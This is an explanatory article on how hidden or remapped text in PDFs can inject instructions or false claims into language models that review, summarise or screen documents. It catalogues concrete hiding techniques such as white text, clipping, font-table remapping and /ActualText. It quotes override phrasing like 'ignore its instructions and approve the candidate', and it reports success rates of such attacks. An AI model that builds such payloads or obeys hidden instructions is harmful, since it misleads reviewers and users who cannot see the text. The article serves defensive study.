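# Hidden text in PDFs as an attack on AI systems that read documents

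## From abstracts to full PDFs: what the model is given

A Portable Document Format (PDF) file stores what a page looks like separately from the text that software can copy out of it. The two usually match, but an author who knows the format can make a file that looks ordinary on screen but gives an AI system extra or different words. If those words are instructions and the system follows them, the author has carried out a prompt injection, which is an attack on a large language model through the text it processes. People have tried this with CVs and, by 2025, with research preprints containing hidden text addressed to AI reviewers.

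Organisations now routinely give PDFs to language models. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) lists summarising, question answering, data extraction and review among the common uses. It includes invoices, contracts, compliance filings and manuscripts among the documents an outsider might send in. In each case, someone other than the system's user wrote the file.

### Instructions inside the material

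A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user has attached. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. He says the underlying mistake is that developers join their own instructions to untrusted content, then treat the model's answer as though a firm boundary separated the two. In his example, the developer of a recruiting tool tells the model to score a CV against the job requirements, but the CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

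Security researchers call this attack indirect because the candidate in that example never has access to the tool. In the earlier cases, the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that a model will later process for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. The attack worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. In a result close to the PDF case, Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them.

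People hid text for software to read before they used it to attack language models. Web authors put search terms in white type on a white background to raise their pages in search rankings, and job applicants added white keywords to their CVs for the software that sorted applications. Those programs matched and counted words, so a hidden word could at most move a page or a CV up a list. A language model can follow a hidden instruction, for instance to write a favourable review.

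### Why the model has no firm line between data and instructions

SQL injection looks similar to prompt injection, but it has a fix that works. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database never treats the surname as a command, whatever it contains. David C argues that a language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because inside the model there is only ever a next token. Prompt injection may therefore never go away as SQL injection largely has.

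He wants builders to limit the damage instead, partly with fixed rules outside the model about what the system may do, and partly by giving the model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. This is good advice for an email assistant that can send messages, but it helps less with a tool that grades papers, because the attacker is after the grade, which the model still writes even if it can do nothing else.

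Experiments mostly support David C's account of the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported tests of nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the system prompt (the slot reserved for the developer) and the data in the user's slot was not enough to make the models separate them reliably. Prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and fine-tuning all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful.

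Those models are long out of date, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found much the same weakness in newer ones. Services now wrap text in tags that mark its role, such as "user" for the person giving instructions and "tool" for outside material like a web page, which the model should use but never obey. Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that detect these roles from a model's internal activations. The training passages were identical except for their tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The team then tested text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag. In one model, the probe gave this text about an 88% probability of being the user's and 9% of being tool output. This confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, 2% succeeded in the group with the least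 measured confusion and 70% in the group with the most.

Most newer models resist crude attempts. In a test with 100 attacks, Ye and colleagues put a fake user command on a web page, and it worked 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, where it worked 26% of the time. They suspect that the models have memorised familiar attacks but still can't tell where a piece of text came from. They cite human testers who almost always broke models that had near-perfect benchmark scores. If this suspicion is right, a hidden line in unfamiliar wording is more likely to work than the benchmark scores suggest.

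*ASIDE* (2025) is an attempt to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture. A standard model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the rest of the model receives the same word differently depending on whether it appears in an instruction or in data. Someone still has to mark which tokens are data, but this is easy for an uploaded file because everything in it is data. A harder problem is that a hidden passage can state a false result instead of giving an instruction, and a model that correctly treats the passage as data may still repeat it.

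### One paper, two screening tools

Suppose a conference receives more submissions than its committee can read, and has a language model do a first sort.

In the first version of the tool, the author pastes a 200-word abstract into a web form. The tool places the abstract, as a plain string, after its own instructions and asks the model how well the work suits the conference. An author could put an injection in the abstract, but a committee member who opened the submission would normally see the same text the model received, and could read it in about a minute. The exception is that some Unicode characters don't show on screen.

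The second version asks for the whole paper, a 12-page PDF. It's a sensible upgrade, since an abstract gives a poor idea of whether the methods hold up. But the tool now needs ingestion, meaning the steps that turn an uploaded file into the text or images a model receives, and the PDF brings a good deal along with it:

- A renderer draws the page that the committee member sees, following commands that place characters and shapes at given coordinates.
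- An extractor recovers a character string for the model. Liu and Ming stress that it takes its own path through the file, and that the PDF standard, ISO 32000, doesn't require its output to match the drawn page.
- Fonts can travel inside the file. The part of a font that draws a letter is independent of the table that an extractor consults to find out which letter it is.
- Page content can lie in layers. A shape can cover a line of text, and some text never gets painted at all.
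- Figures and scanned pages are images, and an extractor that works only on stored characters will miss any words in them.

Liu and Ming don't consider it a defect that PDFs keep text separate from the drawn page. Search, copy-and-paste and accessibility tools all depend on that separation. The format is also older than any language model, so nobody writing the standard had a reason to require that the text and the drawing match.

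The full PDF also gives the model much more text. In *PDF support*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, Anthropic estimates that a typical page contains 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, so 12 pages would contain 18,000 to 36,000. A 200-word abstract is about 270 tokens, on the usual rule of thumb that three English words make four tokens. The second tool therefore gives the model roughly 70 to 130 times as much text as the first, and a hidden sentence of 30 words would be 0.1 to 0.2% of the full paper's text. The committee adopted the tool because its members couldn't read everything, so they are unlikely to search all 12 pages for one odd sentence.

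Even a member who did read every page would see only what the renderer drew. If the model received the extractor's string, she would need to see that string, and Liu and Ming note that services don't ordinarily show it to their users. Checking the abstract took a minute and settled the matter, whereas checking the PDF takes an hour or more and may be inconclusive.

The author also controls more of what the model is given. The conference limited the web form to 200 words of plain text, but with an upload the author supplies the whole file, including its fonts and layers. Liu and Ming assume an attacker with only this control, which anyone who submits a paper has. The attacker cannot access the model's weights, the system prompt or the software that prepares the file, and has no say in the task the user sets.

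### Three routes from file to model

A service can give the model only the text extracted from a PDF. Liu and Ming name seven widely used rule-based extraction libraries, including pypdf, Poppler and PDFium. Each handles missing or ambiguous information differently, so two tools can extract different strings from the same file. Using only extracted text loses charts and layout, and it includes hidden text wherever the extractor doesn't check what is visible.

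In the second route, the service renders each page as an image, then either runs optical character recognition (OCR) to recover the text or gives the image directly to a model that can process images. The model then works from roughly what a person would see, so it doesn't receive text that isn't drawn on the page.

A service can also send the model both the page image and the extracted text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google state in their current developer guides that they do this.

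According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, its API (the interface a developer's program uses to call the model) extracts text and page images from a PDF and sends both to models with vision, including GPT-4o and later models. Developers can choose low or high detail for the images. The default is high for GPT-5.6 and later models and low for earlier ones. This setting affects only the images, so the model receives the extracted text either way.

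Anthropic says its system does the same for Claude, converting each page into an image and supplying the page's text alongside it. A single request can hold up to 600 pages, or 100 if the model's context window (the amount it can take in at once) is under a million tokens.

Google's *Document understanding* is easier to misread. Its technical details for Gemini 3 models state that Google also extracts the text embedded in a PDF and provides it to the model. But it opens by advertising "native vision" that goes beyond text extraction, and a developer who read only that part might conclude that Gemini models work from images alone. Google doesn't charge for the tokens from the extracted text, so hidden words should not raise the cost of processing a page, and a developer could not detect them by monitoring the bill.

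Sending both the page image and the extracted text makes sense for ordinary documents, since the image preserves charts and layout while the text gives the exact characters. But it also lets an attacker's hidden text reach the model, because an extractor can recover the PDF's text layer whether or not it shows on the page. The image gives the model a chance to notice a mismatch. None of the three companies' guides describes a step that compares the two versions, removes text that doesn't show, or decides which version to use when they differ.

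The guides also cover only the APIs. Liu and Ming found that an API, a cloud-hosted copy and a web chat product can give nominally the same model different views of the same PDF. One web product included extracted text for longer files but not for short ones. So knowing the vendor or model name isn't enough to establish what the model received.

The conference's tool might not use a vendor's PDF handling. A developer who wants to save money, or who already has an extraction library in place, can extract the text first and send the model a plain string. As with the abstract, the model then has no page image to compare the text against. But the committee's position is different, because the text comes from a file the author built, and nobody on the committee has seen the extracted text.

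## How a PDF can show one text and contain another

A PDF page mostly stores text as numeric codes, with commands for drawing them, rather than as words. The renderer turns the codes into shapes, and the extractor turns them into letters.

### One line on two paths

Suppose a line of the submitted paper contains the word "SAFE". The page's content stream, which is its list of drawing commands, selects a font, sets a position and a colour, and then supplies four character codes. In many fonts the code for "S" is the number an ordinary text file would use, but the PDF format doesn't require this. Some fonts number their shapes instead, so the code for "S" could be 7.

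The renderer looks up each code in the font to find a glyph, the drawn form of a character. It paints the glyph, moves along by the glyph's width and goes on to the next code. It can do this without identifying the shape as a letter, so a glyph can be any drawing, such as a snowflake.

The extractor starts from the same four codes but needs characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's scripts. Liu and Ming describe three places where it can get them, in order of priority:

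1. The font may carry a table called /ToUnicode, which lists the Unicode text for each code. If the table is there, the extractor uses it.
2. Without that table, the extractor turns to the font's encoding, which links codes to glyph names, and looks up each name in a public list that Adobe maintains.
3. If the font has no usable encoding either, the extractor treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

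At no point does the extractor look at the glyph.

The standard is less strict than this about the last step. Its clause 9.10, *Extraction of Text Content*, adds a method for the large fonts that Chinese, Japanese and Korean need, then lets software use any character if every method fails. Using the raw code is common, but the standard allows other choices. DynaPDF, for example, converts text in a symbol font without a /ToUnicode table to code page 1252, an older Western European character set, according to MonkeyBread Software's *DynaPDF Manual*.

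The /ToUnicode table exists because shapes and letters often don't match one to one. Typesetters draw "ffl" as a single joined shape, called a ligature, so one code on the page has to become three letters in the text, or a search for "baffle" would fail. Clause 9.10 uses this example, and it allows a single code to stand for up to 512 bytes of text, which is 256 ordinary characters in the encoding it specifies and far more than any ligature needs.

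### Why the standard doesn't require agreement

The PDF Association's *PDF 1.7* explains that ISO 32000-1, the first international standard for PDF, is technically identical to Adobe's reference for PDF 1.7. Adobe's wording can therefore stand in for the standard's. Clause 9.10 gives the aim of text extraction as finding what text means "as opposed to its rendered appearance", but it contains no instruction to compare the two.

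Much of the information that text extraction depends on is optional. The PDF Association's *Text*, a set of corrections to the newer edition of the standard, still lists /ToUnicode as an optional entry for composite fonts, the type that holds very large character sets. The PDF Association also notes that reliable extraction may require the software that creates a PDF to record which characters each glyph represents. The accuracy of the extracted text therefore depends on whoever made the file, who may omit this information through carelessness or falsify it deliberately.

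Some PDFs also carry tags, which describe a document's logical structure for screen readers and similar software. According to *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, accessibility guidance from the web standards body W3C, the file stores this structure separately from the visible content, in an order that can be entirely independent of where things appear on the page. Software may skip an element or replace it with alternate text, depending on the software's purpose, according to a page of Adobe's reference reproduced in VeryPDF's *Tagged PDF*, because tagging is not meant "to prescribe what the consumer application should do".

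Another page of the reference, reproduced in VeryPDF's *Document Interchange*, requires software to process hidden text in a tagged document, whether the text is clipped, matches the background or lies under something else, because it may become visible later. An extractor that returns white text from such a document is working as the format's designers intended.

Liu and Ming define soundness and completeness, two properties of text extraction that document tools assume but the PDF standard doesn't guarantee. They write *V(D)* for the claims a person can see in document *D*, and *Xₑ(D)* for the claims in the text that extractor *e* produces. Extraction is sound if *Xₑ(D)* contains no material claim that is missing from *V(D)* or contradicts it. It is complete if it leaves out nothing in *V(D)* whose absence would change the result of the task. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting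 it changes the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. A lost hyphen would violate neither property. For the conference, soundness means that the model receives no result the committee can't see, and completeness means that it also receives the paper's stated limitations.

One catalogue lists 25 "extraction gaps" (EG01 to EG25), which are ways the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the text a reader sees. It groups them into four families: hidden text (11 gaps), semantic overrides (3), reading-order splits (3) and font-decoding splits (8).

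### Hidden text

Hidden text is the family of techniques most people have in mind, and the only one in which the author adds words to the page and makes them invisible. Their character codes are in the content stream like any others, so an extractor that doesn't track visibility returns the hidden text too.

| Gap | What the file contains | Why a reader sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EG04 | Text in a mode that neither fills nor outlines letters | The renderer paints no glyphs |
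| EG05 | White text on a white background | The glyphs match what is behind them |
| EG06 | Text placed below the visible page | The renderer stops at the page edge |
| EG07 | Text at a font size near zero | The glyphs are too small to read |
| EG08 | Fully transparent text | The glyphs leave the background unchanged |
| EG09 | Text outside the active clipping path, a boundary on where drawing shows | The renderer cuts the text away |
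| EG10 | Text with an opaque shape drawn over it | The shape covers the glyphs |
| EG11 | Text that itself serves as a clipping path | The letters limit later drawing but leave no mark |
| EG12 | Text with zero height | The glyphs collapse |
| EG13 | Text squeezed to almost no width | The glyphs are illegible |
| EG14 | Text on a layer that is switched off | The viewer leaves out the layer |

The covering shape in EG10 works because a renderer paints in sequence, drawing the sentence first and then the rectangle over it. The extractor collects codes in the same sequence, but the rectangle contains no text, so the extracted sentence is unaffected. This is one of the two kinds of hidden overlay. The other puts the unpainted text of EG04 on top of something visible, usually a scanned page.

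Murray (2025) independently compiled a similar list in *PhantomLint* while building a detector. It includes eight of these eleven constructs, omitting text as a clipping path, zero height and extreme squeezing. He calls matching the text color to the background the most common method. A PDF page has a crop box, which limits what viewers display, and a larger media box around it. Murray therefore separates off-page text that sits between the two boxes from text outside both. Software differs in which of the two it returns.

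An extractor can filter out some of these techniques much more easily than others. It can catch off-page, tiny or zero-height text by checking the numbers that position and scale the text. To catch white text, it also has to check the background colour, because white text on a dark banner is visible. To catch covered text, it has to track everything drawn afterwards, which takes most of the work of rendering the page.

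### Semantic overrides

A semantic override leaves the visible text alone and changes the characters the file assigns to it. In Liu and Ming's first example (EG01), the page contains a code that displays as "R", but one altered entry in the font's /ToUnicode table maps that code to "A". The extractor correctly follows the table and returns "A". The change affects every use of that code in that font on the page.

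The committee member has no white text or covering box to find here. If she copied the line into a text editor, she might notice the wrong letter, but only if her PDF viewer extracts text the same way as the conference's tool.

The second example (EG02) replaces a whole span of text using /ActualText, a PDF attribute that an author can attach to a piece of content to specify its proper text. The page displays "SAFE", but the attribute contains "FRAUD", so an extractor that uses the attribute returns "FRAUD". EG03 does the same thing one character at a time. Extractors that apply only whole-span replacements may then replace some characters, insert odd spaces or return the visible word.

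"FRAUD" is stored in the file as a label on visible text, so a filter that removes unpainted or white text does not remove it. Unlike usual, the better extractor is also less safe here. A crude extractor that ignores /ActualText returns "SAFE", the word on the page, while one with better support for accessibility returns "FRAUD", the attacker's word.

### Reading order

In a reading-order split, the page shows every word, but the file stores the words in a different order. This is possible because a content stream gives each fragment of text its own coordinates, so software can write the fragments in any order without changing how the page looks. For example, a page could show "Method A outperforms Method B" while the file stores "Method B outperforms Method A". An extractor that follows the file's order would recover every word correctly but report the opposite result.

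EG15 is a short example of this kind of rearrangement. EG16 uses a grid of six items in two columns, which a person reads across the rows as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the left column first, so an extractor that follows that order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. In a table of treatments and outcomes, this would separate each treatment from its result. EG17 repeats the test with three columns.

Extractors can instead sort the fragments by position, which Liu and Ming note may recover the order a person sees. This doesn't always work, because a person reads across the rows of a table but down the columns of a two-column paper, and the coordinates of the two can be similar. Software can therefore mistake one layout for the other, and an attacker can exploit the error.

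### Font decoding

The last family depends on how an extractor handles missing font information. Two of the eight gaps (EG18 and EG24) use Type 3 fonts, in which each glyph is a small drawing with a name. A separate table links codes to names. If the font has no /ToUnicode table, an extractor may infer the letter from the drawing's name, but a drawing named "C" need not look like a C. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows "ABC" and an extractor that relies on the names returns "CAB".

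They add that a check comparing the two texts would miss this, because both contain the same three letters. That seems too strong, since a check that only counted the letters would miss the difference, but one that also compared their order would find it.

Each of the other six gaps omits one piece of a composite font's description. Renderers still draw the page normally, but extractors fall back on different rules. In EG23, some extractors read the bytes in pairs and turn visible English text into Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. An attacker has much less control than with /ActualText, because the fallback rule determines the extracted text. The likely harm is a wrong or missing field, such as a reference number the model misreports.

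Some of these files aren't valid PDFs. EG21, for instance, removes a font descriptor that the PDF Association's corrections to the standard require. Liu and Ming are right that the standard permits many of the gaps they describe, but others exist because software tolerates mistakes. Developers have good reason to tolerate them, because users expect a slightly broken PDF to open.

### The same features in honest files

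A conference might want to reject any PDF that uses these features. It would lose a lot of legitimate papers.

Searchable scans use invisible text. The scanning software stores a picture of the page, runs OCR on it and lays the recognised words over the picture as unpainted text. The reader sees the scan but can search it and select words. The PDF Association's corrections specify that unpainted text moves the writing position exactly as painted text does, which helps the invisible words keep their proper spacing. Technically, a hidden instruction to an AI reviewer is the same construct as the text over a scanned article.

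The text shown on a page should sometimes differ from the text extracted from it. According to VeryPDF's copy of the reference, breaking a word across lines changes its spelling in some languages. Under the older German rules, "Drucker" (printer) became "Druk-ker" at the end of a line. The page correctly shows a "k" where the extracted word needs a "c", so requiring them to match would introduce an error. /ActualText handles such cases and can also supply the letter for a decorative initial drawn as artwork.

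Architects and engineers put wiring, plumbing and structure on separate layers of one drawing and hide the layers they don't need. Cropped charts can keep labels outside the visible area. People trying to redact a name often draw a black box over it but leave the text in the file, a privacy failure unrelated to language models.

Harmless PDFs often lack font information too, especially in research. Liu and Ming inspected 30 academic papers that their scanner had flagged for Type 3 fonts without /ToUnicode tables. All 30 were harmless, and most were made with TeX, a typesetting system many scientists use.

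The Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists accessibility and content reuse, which both depend on the separate text, among the stated purposes of PDF 2.0. A sensible check has to compare the hidden text with what lies beneath it, because unpainted words are fine over a picture of the same words but need an explanation over blank paper.

### Earlier attacks on the same weakness

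Researchers exploited the difference between a PDF's displayed text and its stored text several years before anyone gave PDFs to chatbots. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) changed how fonts link codes to glyphs, so that a document looked normal to a person but gave different content to online services. They attribute part of the danger to people trusting a PDF as a finished document because most of them lack the tools to edit one.

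One of their three targets was software much like what the conference in this example might use, which matches submissions to reviewers by subject, based on the words in each paper. Some conferences use such software. An author could change the extracted words to steer a paper to a reviewer who had agreed to help, and the paper would still read normally. In the attack on plagiarism detectors, an author changed just enough of the extracted text to get a low but natural-looking similarity score, since a score of zero might attract attention. The attack on search engines made pages appear in the results for unrelated searches.

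All three services matched or counted words, like the older software for sorting CVs, so the weakness is in the extraction step and doesn't depend on language models. Markwood and colleagues observed that such services avoided OCR because it took too much computing. *Content masking attacks against information-based services*, a later patent by the same group (Liu, Lu and colleagues), covers a check that needs less computing. It draws each character from the embedded font, runs OCR on the drawing and compares the result with the character's code. This would catch an altered glyph, but it could miss EG01, where the glyph and the code agree and only the /ToUnicode entry is false, unless the check also read that table.

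Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, applied the idea to language models. Their malicious fonts also change the glyph. In a TrueType font, a common kind, a table divides the character codes into ranges and gives each range an offset, and the renderer finds the position of a glyph by a simple sum:

glyph index = offset + character code

The exclamation mark has code 33. In the paper's example, its range has an offset equivalent to −28, so the renderer draws glyph number 5. A different offset would produce a different glyph for the same code, and the paper shows how a "3" in the file can appear on the page as an "a". A person can then see a different sentence on the page from the one the codes spell.

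A malicious font draws the wrong glyph for a correct character code, whereas EG01 keeps the correct glyph and changes the /ToUnicode table used to extract the text. Because the font method doesn't depend on that table, it also works in web pages, which don't have one. For his tests, Murray built a simpler font that draws every character as a blank, which makes the method another way to hide text.

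Xiong and colleagues tried to make models pass on hidden content from PDFs and web pages, and succeeded more often with PDFs. Prompts that pushed a corporate slogan worked 70% of the time in PDFs and 47% in HTML. Prompts that pushed a political view worked 63% of the time in PDFs and 20% in HTML. Xiong and colleagues suggest that HTML markup interferes with the hidden prompt, while a PDF's more static structure preserves it. Repeating the prompt raised the success rate from 10% for a single copy to as much as 50% for many. A slogan prompt worked 40% of the time near the top of the document and 20% near the bottom.

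These numbers are only a rough guide. The format results are all multiples of one thirtieth and the position results are multiples of one tenth, so the samples were probably small, and a ten-point difference in position may reflect a single attempt. The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old by now. An attack succeeds only if the service's extractor gives the model the hidden text and the model then acts on it, so a failure could mean either that the model didn't follow the prompt or that the extractor garbled it.

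### How Liu and Ming found the 25 gaps

Earlier researchers mostly started with a trick and showed that it worked. Liu and Ming searched the format more systematically. They started from the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that list the objects a PDF can contain and the rules for each. They used a language model to suggest places where two reasonable programs might behave differently, with a quote from the relevant table entry for each suggestion. They treated these suggestions only as hypotheses, which seems right because language models readily invent details of a specification.

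A generator then turned the proposals into small test PDFs, each with several variations, giving 532 groups of tests. Liu and Ming ran them through open-source PDF engines and compared the engines' rendered images and extracted text, ignoring differences in spacing. In 154 groups, at least two engines produced different images or text. In 72 of these, about 14% of all groups, the extracted text differed, which can change what a text-based tool gives its model.

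Disagreement between engines alone isn't an attack, because the page may look different too. Many of the 72 groups also shared a cause. Liu and Ming merged groups with the same cause and the same pattern of output, then made one test file for each resulting group. They kept the 25 files in which the page looked stable, the extracted text wasn't empty and differed from the page, and one main mechanism explained the difference.

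To check whether the constructs would survive outside these tiny, artificial documents, Liu and Ming moved EG01 to EG14 into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. Each planted marker appeared in the output of at least one of six text-extraction tools. They didn't report the same check for the reading-order and font-decoding gaps.

The 25 gaps can be merged into about 17 distinct ideas, because EG03, EG17 and EG24 are variants of other entries and six font gaps each remove one item from a composite font. Liu and Ming say that 14 of the gaps have no direct counterpart in earlier attacks on PDF-reading models. That count is probably one too high. EG09 relies on clipping, which Murray had already used to hide prompts in PDFs, and Liu and Ming don't include his paper in their comparison with earlier work.

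The catalogue is incomplete, and Liu and Ming don't claim otherwise. It doesn't cover text in a file's metadata or the invisible Unicode characters that could also turn up in a pasted abstract. Their search covered only the variations their templates could produce and the engines they ran. The first filter also kept a group only when engines disagreed with each other, so it would discard a construct that made every engine draw the same harmless page and extract the same false text.

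## How hidden text differs from injection in plain text

When the hidden text is a command, Liu and Ming's catalogue mostly amounts to 25 ways to deliver a familiar attack, prompt injection. Hidden text also causes problems of its own, because a check on the extracted text can't establish whether the author hid anything, and hidden words can mislead a model without telling it to do anything.

### Two views of one file

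Take a paper about attacks on AI reviewers that quotes, in ordinary black type, a sentence telling an AI reviewer to recommend acceptance. Call this file A. Now make a copy, B, and turn the sentence white. An extractor that ignores colour returns the same string from both files, although a person sees different pages. With *V* for what a person can see and *X* for what the extractor returns:

*X(A) = X(B), but V(A) ≠ V(B)*

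A detector that receives only the string gets identical input from both files, so it has to classify them the same way. If it flags both, it wrongly flags an honest author's file, and if it passes both, it misses an attack. A more capable detector would do no better with the same input.

In Liu and Ming's sense, extracted text is sound if it has no material additions or contradictions, and complete if it has no material omissions. Checking either condition requires comparing the text with the page. If a submitted paper contains a white sentence claiming that a second trial confirmed the result, that sentence breaks soundness. If an altered font table turns a 31% dropout rate on the page into 3% in the text, it breaks both conditions, because the model receives the false figure instead of the true one. An extractor that loses the limitations section breaks only completeness. A searchable scan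 with accurate OCR breaks neither condition, although all its text is invisible.

A hidden command fits these definitions less well, because "recommend acceptance" makes no claim. Liu and Ming exclude obedience to commands from their study. The obvious way to extend the definitions is to treat any text as material if it changes the result of the task.

They also apply the conditions to the model's output. A service can therefore extract a false claim and still give a sound answer if the model detects the mismatch and leaves the claim out. A model that receives only the extracted string cannot detect the mismatch.

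*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), a benchmark of PDFs with hidden prompts, connects this to hyperproperties in computer security. A hyperproperty is a condition on a set of program runs. An observer can tell from a single run that a program deleted a file, but has to compare runs with different passwords to learn whether the password affects the program's public output. Murray drew on the same idea for PhantomLint, which compares a passage's extracted text with OCR of the part of the page where the passage is located.

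The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of *V(D)*, which no file contains. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, defines the human view relative to a particular application because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. OCR doesn't match human eyesight perfectly either. Murray found that his OCR program could read text one shade away from white on a white page. The hidden sentence would have appeared in both views and the comparison would have missed it, so he blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

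### What a text classifier can still do

Real files rarely come in pairs with matching text, so the wording around an injection can help show whether it was hidden. A security paper usually introduces the injection it quotes, whereas a hidden one may appear abruptly between two unrelated sentences. A classifier could learn to use this difference. But the attacker writes the hidden text and can include the same kind of scholarly introduction. This presumably makes a model less likely to obey the injection, but it doesn't remove the problem.

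Murray's paper quotes many injections but hides none, and he expects text-only methods to raise false alarms on papers like it. Existing detectors seem to rely heavily on vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that a simple word-based detector gave a 0.717 probability of injection to a request to explain why a phrase about disregarding the system prompt is risky, and 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. The detector's developers could inspect which words drove the score. More advanced detectors have made similar mistakes. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two purpose-built guard models flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore".

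Missing a hidden instruction is worse for the conference than flagging a harmless paper. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors all gave low scores, between 0.003 and 0.070, to an innocuously worded instruction placed inside a longer document. These detectors would therefore probably miss a polite hidden request while stopping a paper that quotes a rude one.

A classifier that recognizes every injection by its wording still cannot tell whether the text is hidden. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 20 quote an injection openly and 5 hide one. The classifier flags all 25, although 20 of them are innocent. This is still useful, because a person can inspect 25 files. PhantomLint works in roughly this way, using suspicious wording to choose which passages to compare with the visible page. It never compares passages whose wording looks harmless, so it would miss a hidden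 false result that is worded like a true one.

### What conversion throws away

A white sentence in a PDF has a colour, a position and a background, but once an extractor converts the file to a plain string, the sentence looks like the rest of the text. According to Thienpreecha and Subramanian, this conversion can lose coordinates, drawing modes, the structure of the content stream, annotations, font information and disagreements between extractors. They argue that a guardrail applied after conversion therefore runs without the evidence that explains why a passage is suspicious.

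It becomes harder to tell that text was hidden as it moves further from the original PDF. Many organisations split extracted documents into short passages and store them in a search index, which a model later uses to answer questions. Li points out that a planted claim can then affect answers given to other users. Those users may never have opened the file, and any part of the passage they see will look like normal text.

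A service can avoid some of this by keeping the PDF, or by having the extractor record each word's colour, size and position. Both approaches still need a further check. Li found hidden text in 7% of 1,000 real Word files, and 71% of 312 presentations had speaker notes, which an audience doesn't see but many extractors return. A tool that flagged every such feature would flag mostly harmless files. A record of colour and position also would not reveal a font remapping, because the word on the page is black and in its proper place. A tool can detect the remapping only by checking whether the drawn letter matches the font's table.

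### False content without a command

Research on prompt injection has mostly dealt with instructions. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that an attacker can steer an AI agent without instructions, by using biased or false information that defences looking for hidden commands won't find.

Li tested this with current models, using files that contained no instructions. One file had a hidden claim of a security certification that did not appear in the visible report. In another, the extractor skipped a manual's footer, which gave a pressure limit of 80 psi. A spreadsheet displayed a total of $1,000 but stored 1,000,000, and an audit report had a hidden "un" in front of the visible word "authorized".

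GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each received the extracted text with a plain question about it, ten times per file. All 120 responses gave the attacker's answer. When Li supplied text from clean versions of the files, all 120 responses were correct. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but those were inflated in the extracted text too, so the sum matched.

These scores are little evidence of how cautious the models are, because Li's prompt told them to use only the supplied text, and ten repetitions with one file mainly show that the result is stable. But Li changed only the text, so the experiment does show that the text caused the difference. The pattern held for a further 28 files, where the models were misled in all 84 answers from ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 from text that Li had rebuilt to match what Office displays. The models did better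 on the rebuilt text because it matched the displayed document, not because they resisted commands better.

The spreadsheet trick depends on number formats, which PDFs don't have. White text is a close PDF equivalent of the hidden certification, and font remapping is a close equivalent of the altered word. Liu and Ming's PDF tests also used false claims instead of commands. If the page shows a dropout rate of 31% but the conference's model receives "3%" and reports that, it has summarised its input accurately.

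### Could a better model make hiding irrelevant?

An engineer could reasonably object that the attention to PDFs is misplaced because hidden text is only a way to deliver ordinary prompt injection. The list of hiding tricks is long and incomplete, legitimate files use many of the same features, and every new document format adds more tricks. The model is the one component that all these attacks have to pass through. If it never followed instructions found in a document, an injected command would fail whether the text was hidden or visible, and whether it was in a PDF, an email or a web page.

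*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes methods that mark where outside data begins and ends, and others that train a model to follow instructions only from a reserved channel. It also reports that attackers who adapt to such defences have repeatedly broken them, and cites an argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that agents may always be susceptible. The engineer's model therefore doesn't exist yet and may never exist.

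If we grant it anyway, the engineer is right about hidden commands, and the conference would have little reason to look for them except as evidence of misconduct. But the model would still need to treat a document's claims as true in order to summarise it, so it would still report the 3% dropout rate. Defences that restrict what an agent may do have the same gap. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that controlling actions does not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. CaMeL, one of the designs it discusses, explicitly excludes this problem from its goals.

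Readers can challenge a false statement only if they can see it. Hidden text therefore deserves separate attention, even though, as the engineer points out, no model can prevent authors from lying in visible text either. An author who prints a false dropout rate exposes it to the committee and to every later reader. With a remapped font, the printed page shows the true rate and only the model receives the false one. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output, which is roughly how a committee with a screening tool works.

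Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check what they retrieve against outside evidence and weigh how trustworthy each source is, much as automated fact-checking systems do. These checks could expose a false security certification, but they are much less useful for a new experimental result, which may appear only in the submitted paper. The visible page of the same file is the evidence most likely to expose the false figure.

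### Invisible characters in a plain abstract

Plain text can also hide content, because a string can contain invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 Unicode control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. 130 of the characters had no visible effect in any of the three. An author could therefore submit a plain-text abstract that looks ordinary but contains a message human reviewers can't see.

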